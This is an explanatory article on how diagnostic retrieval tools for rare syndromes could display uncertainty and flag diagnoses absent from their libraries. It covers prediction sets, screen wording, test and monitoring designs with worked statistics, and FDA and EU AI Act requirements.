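*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a prediction set may be better than a single answer with a confidence value at conveying that several diagnoses fit the evidence. It adds that it was still unclear how prediction sets affect people's decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

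The main theoretical objection is that a set contains less information than the probabilities behind it. Suppose a tool has well-calibrated probabilities for two patients and builds each patient's set by adding diagnoses, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability reaches 90%.

| | A | B | C | All others | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 80% | 8% | 4% | 8% | A, B, C |
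| Second patient | 34% | 31% | 27% | 8% | A, B, C |

Both patients get the same set, although A is far more likely than the alternatives for the first patient and barely ahead for the second. For the first patient, a clinician who knew only the set and picked from it at random would be right 31% of the time, while one who chose the most probable diagnosis would be right 80% of the time. In theory, a clinician who makes perfect use of calibrated probabilities can never do better by using the set instead, because the set can be worked out from the probabilities.

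The best argument for sets is that clinicians may not use probabilities perfectly. The skin study suggests that a large percentage beside one diagnosis can lead doctors to abandon their own correct answer. A set without percentages would reduce this influence, but it would also lose some of the benefit when the tool's first choice is right. The coverage figure doesn't measure the overall effect on clinicians' decisions, so experiments with clinicians are needed.

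Clinicians also have information that the tool lacks. Suppose the first patient's family history makes A very unlikely. A clinician who sees only "A, 80%" has to reject that answer and gets no help finding another, whereas the set also offers B and C. Listing the three diagnoses with their percentages would help just as much and keep the ranking. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* discusses how developers should design prediction sets for experts who are expected to add their own knowledge, since a method that treats the tool's information as complete may not produce the most useful list.

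When the correct diagnosis is missing from the list, the clinician may still take the list to be complete, much as the clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues may have taken a missing score to rule out a condition. A geneticist who then orders tests only for A, B and C would miss the disease, even if the set had the coverage its developers promised.

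## What the screen should say when no close record exists

In the earlier example, two children each had a 4 to 1 vote for diagnosis A, but the second child's nearest record was at a distance of 0.80. A tool could still correctly report that diagnosis A had 80% of the weighted vote. The table compares that display with a better one for the same child, using hypothetical patient counts.

| Part of the screen | Bad version | Better version | Basis for the change |
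|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Top match: diagnosis A | No close match found | Experiment, but with wildlife photographs |
| Number | 80% | The first suggestion was right for 8 of 255 earlier patients with matches this weak | Arithmetic for removing the 80%, judgement for the replacement |
| Similar patients | 4 of 5 similar patients had A | Nearest stored patient: distance 0.80. When the library includes the diagnosis, the nearest patient is usually within 0.75 | Judgement |
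| None of these | Not mentioned | The first ten suggestions included the right diagnosis for 28 of the 255 and missed it for 227 | Judgement |
| Meaning | Low confidence | This result does not rule out any disorder | Judgement, prompted by an experiment with hidden scores |
| Next step | Not mentioned | Check that the child faces the camera. Add clinical findings and search again. If you still suspect a syndrome, consider sequencing or refer to genetics | Judgement and published advice |
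| List | Ten disorders, open | Ten weak suggestions, closed until clicked | Judgement |

### Why a similarity of 0.42 is not 42%

A cosine similarity of 0.42 means that two embeddings point in directions about 65 degrees apart, and it is not a probability. Ten disorders can each have a record with a similarity of 0.42, but they cannot each be 42% likely to be the patient's only diagnosis. In the test by Reiter and colleagues, 0.42 was the median top score for unaffected people, whose chance of having the suggested syndrome was zero. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that a language model's next-word probabilities are not probabilities of disease.

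To replace the score with an observed frequency, a developer can run the tool on earlier patients from the clinic, leaving each patient's own records out of the library. The group should include people who turned out to have no syndrome and patients whose diagnosis the library lacks. The developer then counts how often the tool was right within each range of distance. These counts extend the earlier hypothetical clinic, where the library covered 70% of patients, and assume that every patient eventually got a firm answer:

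| Nearest distance | Patients | First suggestion right | Diagnosis in first ten | In library but not in first ten | Not in library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 295 | 180 | 240 | 40 | 15 |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | 450 | 90 | 180 | 135 | 135 |
| Above 0.75 | 255 | 8 | 28 | 77 | 150 |

A similarity of 0.42 is a distance of 0.58, which falls in the top row. The first suggestion was right for 180 of the 295 patients in that row, or 61%, so "42%" would have been too low in this clinic, though far too high for the unaffected people in the real test.

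The second child is in the bottom row, where the first suggestion was right 3% of the time. With 255 patients in that row, the true rate is plausibly between about 2% and 6%. If the row had only 12 patients and the tool had been right for one of them, the range would be about 2% to 35%, and it would be better to merge two rows or state that too few earlier patients had such weak matches.

A similarity score can differ greatly from the frequency of disease. DermaSensor's light-based handheld device for skin cancer labels a positive result "Investigate Further" and gives it a score from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean greater similarity to malignant lesions, according to the FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics. The manufacturer reports that in primary care 39.6% of lesions scoring 8 to 10 were malignant, compared with 18.4% of those scoring 4 to 7 and 5.9% of those scoring 1 to 3. Someone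 could easily misread 9 out of 10 as a 90% chance of cancer.

In a second study, at dermatology clinics, the figures for melanoma alone were 47.4%, 20.5% and 10.3%. So the same score can correspond to a different frequency when the clinic or the question changes. A hospital that copies another hospital's table could mislead its clinicians almost as badly as one that displays the raw score.

### Words, numbers and pictures

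Radiologists have the best-developed guidance on wording. Slides from the ACR, the American College of Radiology, cite a survey in which radiologists and referring clinicians agreed poorly on how to rank 12 common terms for certainty. They also reproduce a scale with only five levels:

| Term | Estimated certainty |
|---|---|
| Consistent with | above 90% |
| Suspicious for, or probable | about 75% |
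| Possible | about 50% |
| Less likely | about 25% |
| Unlikely | below 10% |

*How sure are you, doctor?* presents the scale, which Panicek and Hricak developed in 2009 and include in every radiology report so that readers don't have to remember it. Even familiar phrases can cover a wide range of probabilities. MIT News described research in 2025 that represents each phrase as a spread of probabilities. "Consistent with" clustered around 90% to 100%, while "may represent" spread broadly around 50%.

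When a retrieval tool has good evidence about a diagnosis, it could use terms such as "unlikely" with the observed frequency beside them. These terms are less suitable when the match is weak. "Diagnosis A: unlikely" sounds like evidence against A, but the search has mostly failed to find evidence for or against any diagnosis. "No close match found" avoids that problem because it describes the search.

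"Low confidence" is also too vague because it doesn't show the source of the uncertainty. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) distinguishes unavoidable uncertainty from gaps in a model's knowledge, which may call for more data or an expert. Clinicians who see only a single confidence score can mistake a gap in the model for a medically complex patient.

The screen should give numbers as well as words. *A qualitative exploration of clinicians’ strategies to communicate risks to patients* notes that the literature advises against giving risks in words alone. That advice is about patients, but the disagreement over radiology terms suggests that clinicians need numbers too.

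A picture can put a distance in context. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* (2026) proposes showing a patient's uncertainty score with the minimum, maximum and interquartile range of distances in the training data. A retrieval tool could draw a line from 0 to 2, shade the range where correct matches usually fall and mark the patient's distance at 0.80. The drawing takes little space, and the clinician doesn't have to learn what 0.80 means.

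*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (2026), a review of health professionals' views, recommends using colour to show levels of risk, with thresholds that stay consistent across settings. But first suggestions at a distance of 0.80 may be right more often in one hospital than in another. The colour should therefore depend on the observed frequency of correct first suggestions. Amber, for example, might always mean that fewer than one in ten were right.

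The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends more generally that software output include relevant unknowns, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input, and that developers explain the basis of a recommendation in plain language without overloading the reader. This advice is not binding, and it appears among the conditions for software to fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for that exemption, even if the photographs were originally taken for another purpose. A facial matching tool would therefore remain a device even if it followed the advice, but the advice is still sensible.

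### Whether to show the list

Unlike the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, an earlier one showed some wrong answers with a warning, although its participants were members of the public looking for animals in photographs from the Serengeti. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, showed 198 people 80 difficult images each. An AI model had deferred on every image, meaning that it was too uncertain to decide alone, and its predictions were right for half of them. Participants saw one of four messages with each image:

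| Message | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| The model deferred, with its prediction | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report. For images the model got wrong, accuracy fell to 41.9% when participants saw only the prediction, but averaged 50.6% across the other three conditions. A warning seems to have removed most of the harm from a wrong prediction. Leaving out the prediction worked even better, perhaps because people looked more carefully at an image once they knew it was difficult.

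Bondi and colleagues do not expect these exact results to hold for other data or for people with more expertise. A yes-or-no prediction is also simpler than a list of ten disorders, any of which might give a geneticist an idea. The experiment supports putting a warning on weak matches, but it does not show whether a clinic should hide the list.

A reasonable compromise is to put the warning first and keep the list closed until the clinician clicks on it. None of these experiments compared a warning above the list with one below it. But doctors in the skin study by Tschandl and colleagues spent less than five seconds on a lesion when they were shown percentages, so clinicians might decide before reading a warning at the bottom.

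If the tool closes the list, it should close the whole list, because hiding only some disorders could draw attention to the rest.

When the program in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues hid a score, it showed the message "the model defers to you" but did not remind clinicians that the condition might still be present. A better display would therefore state that the result does not rule out any disorder. Nobody has tested whether that sentence would reduce missed treatment.

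### Neighbours and "none of these"

When the match is weak, the first screen needs to show only one or two stored patients. The tool should group distant patients with the same diagnosis under one entry, so that they do not look like separate pieces of evidence, and give the distance of the nearest one.

The screen should also label each stored patient with a date and source. Walusimbi and colleagues label retrieved assessments in Aletheia this way because a clinician might otherwise mistake a repeated recommendation for fresh confirmation. In *Can surgeons trust AI?*, Brandenburg, Müller-Stich and colleagues (2025) describe showing similar patients along with whether the model's prediction for each was correct. This could be especially useful for a retrieval tool, because the geneticist has a concrete reason for doubt if the tool's first suggestion for the nearest stored patient was wrong.

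The screen should present "none of these" as a result with its own frequency, rather than as a disclaimer. For the 255 patients with the weakest matches, the first ten suggestions missed the right diagnosis 89% of the time. These misses comprised 77 patients whose diagnosis was in the library and 150 whose diagnosis was not. A better photograph or a longer list might help the first group, but the second needs a source other than the library. The clinician should also be able to select "none of these" as an answer.

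### Specimen messages

A clinician needs to know what the search found, why confidence is low and what to do next. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* recommends a similar structure for drug-safety alerts, with the finding, brief evidence, a confidence band and a suggested action. In *Thyroid nodule and lymph node metastasis assessment from ultrasound images*, the software flags probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 and can suggest more imaging views. But a patient with an unknown disease could score 0.9 and get no flag.

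The tool should check the photograph first. For a toddler looking away from the camera, it could display:

> This photograph is not suitable. The child's head is turned about 30 degrees to one side, which can make a symmetrical face look uneven. The tool has not searched the library. You can take another photograph with the child facing the camera, or search by clinical findings.

This is the one situation in which there should be no list at all. If the photograph is suitable, D-Score or a similar program can check the face next. For the boy whose slow speech comes from hearing loss, the message might be:

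> This tool found no close match and no unusual facial features. The library contains only patients with syndromes, so the search lists syndromes for any face. Some syndromes cause few facial signs, so this result does not rule one out. The speech delay may have other causes, and a hearing test is a reasonable first step in looking for them. A genetics referral is appropriate if other findings suggest a syndrome.

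The library may include a disorder but have few patients like this one. The tool can check for this by counting records by age and ancestry. For the infant of Nigerian parents, it could display:

> The search found no close match. The library has only four patients under one year old with African ancestry, so it may include this child's disorder but no similar case. Add examination findings, such as a heart or limb abnormality, and search again by findings. Consider asking a geneticist who has seen these disorders in infants.

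When none of these checks explains the poor match, an absent diagnosis becomes more likely:

> The library has no close match for this patient. The photograph is suitable and the face has unusual features, but the nearest stored patient is at a distance of 0.84. The library lacked the diagnosis for 150 of 255 earlier patients with matches this weak. Genome sequencing is worth considering. If it flags a gene, the search can be repeated among the disorders linked to that gene.

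The last message stays tentative because no check can confirm that a disease is missing from the library. If the checks conflict, the general message for the second child is safer than a specific guess.

Fixed rules should choose the message and fill in the measured values, even if a language model writes the rest of the page. Walusimbi and colleagues used fixed rules for a different problem, handling requests for drug doses. Their program screens the clinician's text before the language model runs, and it made no errors on 21 test requests. The test was small, but a fixed rule gives the same result for the same input, and developers can retest it after changing the model.

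### ConfiDx and the missing evidence

The specimen messages explain why a search failed, but a tool can also explain which evidence is missing for a particular diagnosis. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, trained a set of models called ConfiDx to do this from hospital notes. They took diagnostic criteria from professional guidelines and removed some of the supporting evidence from half of the notes. The models learned to give the most likely diagnosis, recognise when the evidence was incomplete and explain what was missing.

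In one example, the most likely diagnosis was acute liver failure, but the note did not meet the criterion that the patient had no earlier cirrhosis. ConfiDx identified the unmet criterion and named the alternative, a sudden worsening of existing cirrhosis. This is much more useful than a "low confidence" message because the clinician can check the patient's history for cirrhosis.

The explanations were usually wrong, however:

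| | Diseases in the training data | Diseases not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete evidence recognised | 59% to 66% | 47% on average |
| Missing evidence explained correctly | 21% to 25% | 14% to 19% |

The ranges cover four versions of the model. Without the special training, they explained about 2% of the missing evidence correctly, so the training helped a lot. But a clinician who relied on the trained models' explanations would still often look for the wrong evidence.

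ConfiDx still helped experts in a test on 200 notes about diseases absent from its training data. Two specialists, one in liver disease and one in emergency medicine, first gave their own diagnoses, and the model then received them. With its output, the specialists recognised uncertainty 10.7% better and explained it 26.3% better, but their diagnoses were barely more accurate. ConfiDx disagreed with the specialists on 28 of the 38 notes they had got wrong. Zhou and colleagues did not test the reverse order, in which the clinician sees the model's diagnosis first. Most retrieval tools work that way, and it gives a wrong suggestion more chance to influence the clinician.

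ConfiDx also checks a note against the criteria for a named disease, which is a different problem from a missing record, and a disease that nobody has described has no criteria. A retrieval tool could still check each weak suggestion against published criteria in the same way. If the patient doesn't meet the criteria for any of the suggested diseases, that is another reason to look outside the library.

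### Ignored warnings, lost leads and persuasive explanations

Clinicians may stop reading a warning that appears too often. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of published studies, found that frequent false alarms added to clinicians' work, and that attempts to communicate uncertainty had both good and bad effects. In the hypothetical clinic, a cut-off of 0.75 would flag about one search in four. The library includes the diagnosis for 105 of the 255 flagged patients. For 77 of those 105, the first ten suggestions miss the diagnosis, so the warning is still useful. The other 28 flags would be false alarms, because they would cast doubt on a list that contained the answer.

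The warning should also be part of the result, not a pop-up the clinician has to dismiss. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) wanted cues they could act on and an uncluttered screen. Details such as the library's composition can go behind a link. These measures should make clinicians less likely to ignore warnings, though that is a judgement. If nearly every search at a clinic produces a warning, improving the library would probably help more than rewording the warning.

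The 28 patients also provide the best argument against removing the list entirely. If the list is one click away, clinicians can still find leads such as the mild facial match to *ARID1B*, which became useful after sequencing. Some clinicians will open the list every time and gain little protection from having it closed, so the warning should stay visible above the open list. The wildlife experiment gives some support for pairing a warning with a doubtful suggestion, but keeping the list closed until someone clicks is based only on judgement.

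The objection to explanations is harder to answer. A paragraph on why diagnosis A fits the patient can make A more convincing even when the match is poor, and the results from ConfiDx show how often a fluent explanation can be wrong. When the match is weak, the tool should therefore explain what the search found, not why a diagnosis fits. It can report the distance, the angle of the head and the number of similar patients in the library, all of which someone can check. If the clinician opens a suggestion, the tool should list the findings that do not fit as prominently as those that do.

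*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) recommends related safeguards as design priorities, including flags for incomplete evidence and prompts to consider alternatives before accepting a suggestion. The study did not test these safeguards. Its randomised simulation found signs that doctors might rely too much on wrong suggestions, but the comparison was inconclusive.

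## Testing the tool before use and monitoring it afterwards

The most direct way to test whether a tool can detect that a diagnosis is missing from its library is to remove a disease from it and then run the tool on patients who have that disease. The testers know the correct diagnosis and that the library does not contain it.

### The disease-removal test

1. Draw a random sample of diseases from the library, some with many records and some with few. Use half of them to set the cut-off and keep the other half for the test.
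2. Take a patient with one of the test diseases and search as usual, leaving out that patient's own records.
3. Hide every record of the disease and search again.
4. Write down the nearest distance, the list and any warning from both searches.
5. Restore the records and go on to the next patient.

Testers should remove one disease at a time from the library. Removing a hundred at once would leave the library sparser and increase the distance between a test case and its nearest match, so absent diagnoses would look easier to detect than they are.

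Searching twice helps separate the effect of the missing disease from other problems. Ideally, the tool gives a warning only in the second search, when the disease is missing. A warning in both searches suggests a poor photograph or an unusual patient. If the second search gives no warning, the tool has failed to flag the missing disease.

Hiding a disease from the tool means removing every record of it, including photographs, patients filed under an older name for the disease, its average embedding and any written description. Testers can block a language model's retrieved sources but not what it learned in training, so they should also record whether it names the hidden disease anyway. This test is stricter than Deep-DxSearch's similarity-removal test because it removes every record.

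The encoder is harder to deal with because its training may have included the hidden disease. If so, it has learned to place those patients away from everyone else, and they will seem more isolated than patients with a truly new disease. The test will then overstate how well the tool detects new diseases. Testers can avoid this by using diseases from outside the training data, such as the 361 rare disorders that Hustinx and colleagues excluded from training. Otherwise the developer has to retrain the encoder without the test diseases, which takes more work.

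Testers can also run the tool with an old copy of the library and an encoder from the same date, on patients whose diseases were added to the library later. This is closer to real use because nobody chose which diseases would be missing.

### Other patients to include

| Group | Whom to include | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected people | Children referred to the clinic who turned out to have no syndrome | No close match |
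| Near misses | Patients with a hidden disease whose closest lookalike stays in the library | A warning |
| Under-represented groups | Infants, for example, whose disease has records only from older children | The right disease on the list, or a warning |
| Poor inputs | The same child facing the camera and turned away, blurred or dark photographs, a photograph of a rash | A request for a new photograph |

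The unaffected children should be photographed at the same clinic and with the same cameras as the patients. Otherwise, the tool may appear to distinguish the two groups by health when it is actually detecting differences in lighting. The groups should also match in age, sex and ethnicity, as in the test by Reiter and colleagues.

Geneticists should choose the lookalike disorders before anyone runs the tool. They might hide the recessive *RNU4-2* disorder from the tool and leave ReNU syndrome in place. In under-represented groups, testers should count useful warnings, where the list lacks the right diagnosis, separately from nuisance warnings, where the list contains it.

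### An accuracy of 85% with every absent diagnosis missed

Suppose a hospital tests a tool on 1,000 patients and hides the diseases of 40 of them. The tool always shows ten suggestions and sometimes adds a warning.

| Group | Patients | Warned | No warning, right diagnosis listed | No warning, right diagnosis not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-represented diseases | 900 | 24 | 800 | 76 |
| Diseases with few records | 60 | 6 | 34 | 20 |
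| Hidden diseases | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 834 | 136 |

The tool listed the right diagnosis for 846 patients (84.6%), including 12 of the 30 whose lists came with a warning. A brochure could accurately quote that percentage without mentioning that all 40 patients with a hidden disease got ten wrong suggestions and no warning.

A buyer should ask for five figures, reported separately for each group where they apply. Here an "answered" patient is one who gets a list without a warning.

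| Figure | Calculation | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed flags | Patients with an absent diagnosis and no warning ÷ all patients with an absent diagnosis | 40/40 = 100% |
| False flags | Covered patients with a warning ÷ all covered patients | 30/960 = 3.1% |
| Share answered | Answered patients ÷ all patients | 970/1,000 = 97.0% |
| Accuracy among answered | Answered patients with the right diagnosis listed ÷ answered patients | 834/970 = 86.0% |
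| Harm from wrong suggestions | Correct unaided diagnoses that clinicians lose with the tool ÷ all correct unaided diagnoses | Needs a reader study |

The failure is visible only in the missed flags. If the tool had flagged all 40 patients whose diagnoses were absent from its database, its accuracy among answered patients would have risen to 834/930, or 89.7%. That is less than four percentage points higher than if it had flagged none of them.

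### How many patients the test needs

Testing a tool on 40 patients is enough to reveal a total failure, but not to measure how well a partly successful tool works. With 40 misses out of 40, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 91% to 100%. With 10 misses, it would run from 14% to 40%, so the tool could be a fairly good detector or a poor one.

The approximate number of patients for a chosen margin of error is

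n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

where p is the expected miss rate. For a miss rate of 25% and a margin of 5 percentage points either way, n is 3.84 × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 0.0025, or 289 patients. A margin of 10 points needs only 73. If nobody can guess the miss rate, 50% is the safe assumption, and the 5-point margin then needs 385.

These numbers assume that each patient adds separate information. Patients with the same disease often don't, since a tool that misses one of them will tend to miss the others. The usual correction multiplies n by

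1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per disease and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (no more than random patients) to 1 (all missed or all flagged together). With ρ at 0.3, which is only an assumption:

| Patients per disease | Multiplier | Patients needed | Diseases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 289 | 289 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 636 | 128 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 1,937 | 97 |

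Hiding many diseases is more efficient than collecting many patients with only a few diseases. To measure near misses equally precisely, the hospital needs a separate sample of this size. False flags need a larger group of covered patients, because a small error in that rate affects nearly everyone. Measuring a false-flag rate of 5% to within 2 percentage points requires 457 covered patients.

Without test cases made by hiding diseases from the tool, a clinic where 4% of patients have an absent diagnosis would have to follow 7,225 consecutive patients to find 289 such patients. The artificial cases save years, but they change the proportion of absent diagnoses. With the error rates of the Oxford energy score, 94% of flags would be right in a test with equal numbers of absent and covered diagnoses, but only 39% would be right in the clinic. To estimate how often flags will be right in the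 clinic, testers should apply the miss and false-flag rates from the test to the clinic's share of absent diagnoses.

### A reader study with missing matches

The removal test measures only the tool's own performance. Measuring harm requires clinicians to diagnose the same patients with and without the tool, ideally weeks apart, with half of the clinicians using the tool first. Some of the patients should have no close match in the tool's records. The clinicians shouldn't know how many, and they need to be able to answer "none of these".

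Suppose 20 clinicians each read 120 cases, 30 of them without a close record. That gives 600 readings of cases without a close record. Without the tool, 150 of those readings are right. With it, 60 of the 150 (40%) become wrong and 20 of the other 450 become right, so accuracy falls from 25% to 18%. Average accuracy over all 120 cases could still improve.

Some of the 60 losses would have happened without the tool, and a comparison group that reads the cases twice without it would show how many. If these losses occurred at the rate seen in Seoul when the AI was right, about a tenth, there would be 15 of them, leaving about 45 attributable to the tool. The 600 readings also come from only 30 patients, and a different 30 could give quite a different result.

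Another group of clinicians should see the tool without its warnings. If this group loses just as many correct diagnoses as the group that sees the warnings, the warnings are not working, however accurate they are. Researchers should also ask each clinician which tests or treatment they would order next.

### A silent trial in the clinic

In a silent trial, the tool runs on the clinic's patients, but nobody treating them sees its output. This tests the tool on the patients who actually come and the photographs that staff actually take. It also exposes mundane but serious faults, such as a connection that attaches the wrong child's photograph.

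If the tool flags 79 of 1,000 patients, the clinic can expect a flag rate between about 6% and 10%, which is precise enough to plan staff time. The miss rate will be much less certain because only about 40 of the 1,000 patients would have an absent diagnosis, and some of them would still be undiagnosed when the trial ended.

Hiding the flags from clinicians during the trial also keeps the comparison fair, because the flags cannot affect who gets tested. Once clinicians can see the flags, they will probably send flagged patients for more sequencing, and a case the tool failed to flag may never be discovered because nobody looked further.

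After launch, the clinic can partly correct for this by following up a random sample of patients the tool did not flag. But if 9 of 921 such patients have a diagnosis missing from the library, a sample of 100 will include only about one of them. A single clinic would learn little from that, so hospitals using the same version of the tool and library should pool their results.

### Monitoring after launch

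The silent trial provides a baseline. At a clinic with 100 patients a month and a flag rate of 7.9%, the monthly number of flags will usually vary between 3 and 13 by chance. A count of 17 or more would be rare enough to investigate. The first explanation to rule out is a new camera, and the second is a change in referrals.

A fall in flags deserves as much attention as a rise, because it can mean that the tool has started to miss patients whose diagnosis is absent from its stored cases. A fall is hard to see in small monthly counts, so staff should add up the flags over three months. They should also plot the median distance from each patient to the nearest stored case, since it can drift for some time before many patients cross the cut-off.

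Running a fixed set of, say, 200 test photographs through the tool every month helps to locate the cause of a rise in patients' distances. If the test photographs' distances change, the software or the library has changed. If they stay the same while the patients' distances rise, either the patients or the way staff photograph them has changed.

Confirmed diagnoses provide the most useful check, though they can take years to arrive. Staff should compare each one with the list the tool gave at the time of the original search, and note which versions of the library and encoder were in use. Repeating the search later would be misleading, because the library may by then contain that patient's own case.

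A patient can be added to the library only after a genetic test or other evidence independent of the tool has confirmed the diagnosis. Suppose a child has an unknown disease, the tool wrongly suggests disorder A, and a geneticist accepts the suggestion and files the child under A. The next child with the same disease will closely match A, and the tool will give no warning.

### Why new records and encoders need new cut-offs

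In the hypothetical clinic with a cut-off of 0.75, the tool flagged half of the patients whose diagnosis was absent from the library, because they had no record within that distance. Suppose the library doubles in size but still lacks these diagnoses. If the new records are spread like the old ones, a patient has a 50% chance of having no old record within 0.75 and a 50% chance of having no new one. The chance of having neither is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so with the same cut-off the tool now misses three-quarters of the absent diagnoses instead of half.

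More generally:

new share flagged = (old share flagged)^(new library size ÷ old library size)

If the library grew by 10%, the share would fall from 50% to 47%. The real fall would probably be smaller, because some patients are unlike almost everyone else and would still have no similar case in a larger library. New records can also add diseases that were missing, which changes the share of the clinic's patients whose diagnosis is absent from the library and makes any frequencies shown on the screen outdated.

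A new encoder changes every distance. If it places unrelated faces about 0.60 apart where the old one placed them 0.80 apart, a cut-off of 0.75 will hardly ever produce a warning. The developer also has to recompute the embedding of every stored record, because distances between embeddings from different encoders are meaningless. Changing how photographs are cropped or which search method is used can cause smaller shifts.

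The developer can fix this by repeating the removal test, which needs no new patients. They set a new cut-off on one group of diseases, check it on another and replace the frequencies shown on the screen. It makes sense to do this after every change of encoder and whenever the library has grown by about 10%. Each check should use diseases that earlier checks did not, or the developer will gradually tune the tool to the test.

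### What the FDA recommends

The FDA issued the latest version of its guidance on clinical decision support software on 29 January 2026, with a minor correction to one from 6 January. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the previous version, from 2022, had argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the law. Under this non-binding guidance, software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device only if it meets all four of these conditions:

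- The software does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern from a measuring system.
- It works with medical information about a patient, or with other medical information such as published studies.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on it.

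Slide matching, like facial matching, fails the image condition. The FDA's examples of devices include software that ranks possible diagnoses from the appearance of an abnormality in an image. A file of genetic variants counts as a pattern, so a tool that matches written findings would become a device if it also analysed such a file.

A tool like CliniqIR, which matches a patient's findings to published abstracts, is more likely to fall outside the definition of a medical device, because the exempt examples include matching patient information to peer-reviewed literature. A library of a hospital's own patients is harder to classify. The FDA expects medical information from sources other than the patient to be accurate, reliable and independently verified. One exempt example compares a patient with similar people in a database, but it uses daily step counts to suggest follow-up for lung disease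 and does not make a diagnosis.

The recommendations on independent review are the most relevant to missing matches. Developers should describe their data, including the diseases and ethnic groups it covers, well enough for a clinician to judge whether it represents the clinic's patients. They should also report validation results and identify groups in which the software is untested or performs unevenly. A list of the diseases missing from the library would be a useful addition, though the guidance does not mention one.

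Whether software counts as a medical device can depend on whether it gives clinicians access to the evidence behind its rankings. Software that ranks cancer drugs can fall outside the definition if it identifies the studies that best match the patient, but a program that ranks depression treatments is a device if it does not identify those studies or provide their full reports. By the same reasoning, a retrieval tool should let the clinician open the matched records and see how well they fit the patient.

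Urgent decisions do not meet the review condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the evidence. The FDA also warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. This bias includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt, which resembles the missed treatment that Jabbour and colleagues found when a score was hidden.

The guidance does not explain how to test software that is a device. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA aimed to finish its guidance on AI-enabled devices and draft advice on generative AI over the coming year. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards, which could affect tools that use a language model to write up retrieved cases.

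### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is binding, and its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, only a narrow category of AI medical devices may fall outside this group, such as certain low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves. Most retrieval-based diagnostic tools will be high-risk because diagnostic software normally needs an outside assessment.

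Three articles of the Act cover limits, human review and accuracy. The last column gives a reasonable way to meet each one with a retrieval tool, but its wording does not come from the Act.

| Article | Requirement | For a retrieval tool |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Instructions must give the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, known circumstances that affect it and, where appropriate, results for specific groups. They must also help users interpret the output | Publish the rate of missed flags on hidden diseases, the library's coverage and results by age and ancestry |
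| 14, human oversight | The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output | Show a warning with weak matches and offer "none of these" as an answer |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Accuracy must be appropriate and consistent throughout the system's life, and the instructions must state it. Systems that keep learning must limit the risk of biased output influencing later input | Recalibrate after changes and add only independently confirmed patients |

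None of the three sets a minimum accuracy for diagnosis or prescribes a disease-removal test, so a developer could publish only the 84.6% from the example and argue that it had stated the tool's accuracy. But leaving out a known inability to detect absent diagnoses would be hard to defend under Article 13, because it is a circumstance that affects accuracy. Article 26 also requires hospitals to follow the instructions, monitor the system's operation and assign competent people to oversee it.

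These requirements do not yet apply. An amending law of July 2026 postponed them until 2 August 2028 for AI systems that are high-risk under product laws, including medical device laws (Council of the EU, 2026). The earlier date of 2 December 2027 applies to separate categories such as employment and education. The European Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the Act fits together with those product laws.

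Tools already on the market before August 2028 are exempt until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that such a change triggers all the high-risk requirements, including a formal conformity assessment. A new encoder could well count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether a larger library would. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

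The timetable for diagnostic tools could still change. A pending reform of the medical device rules, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position early in 2027, according to a Council progress report.
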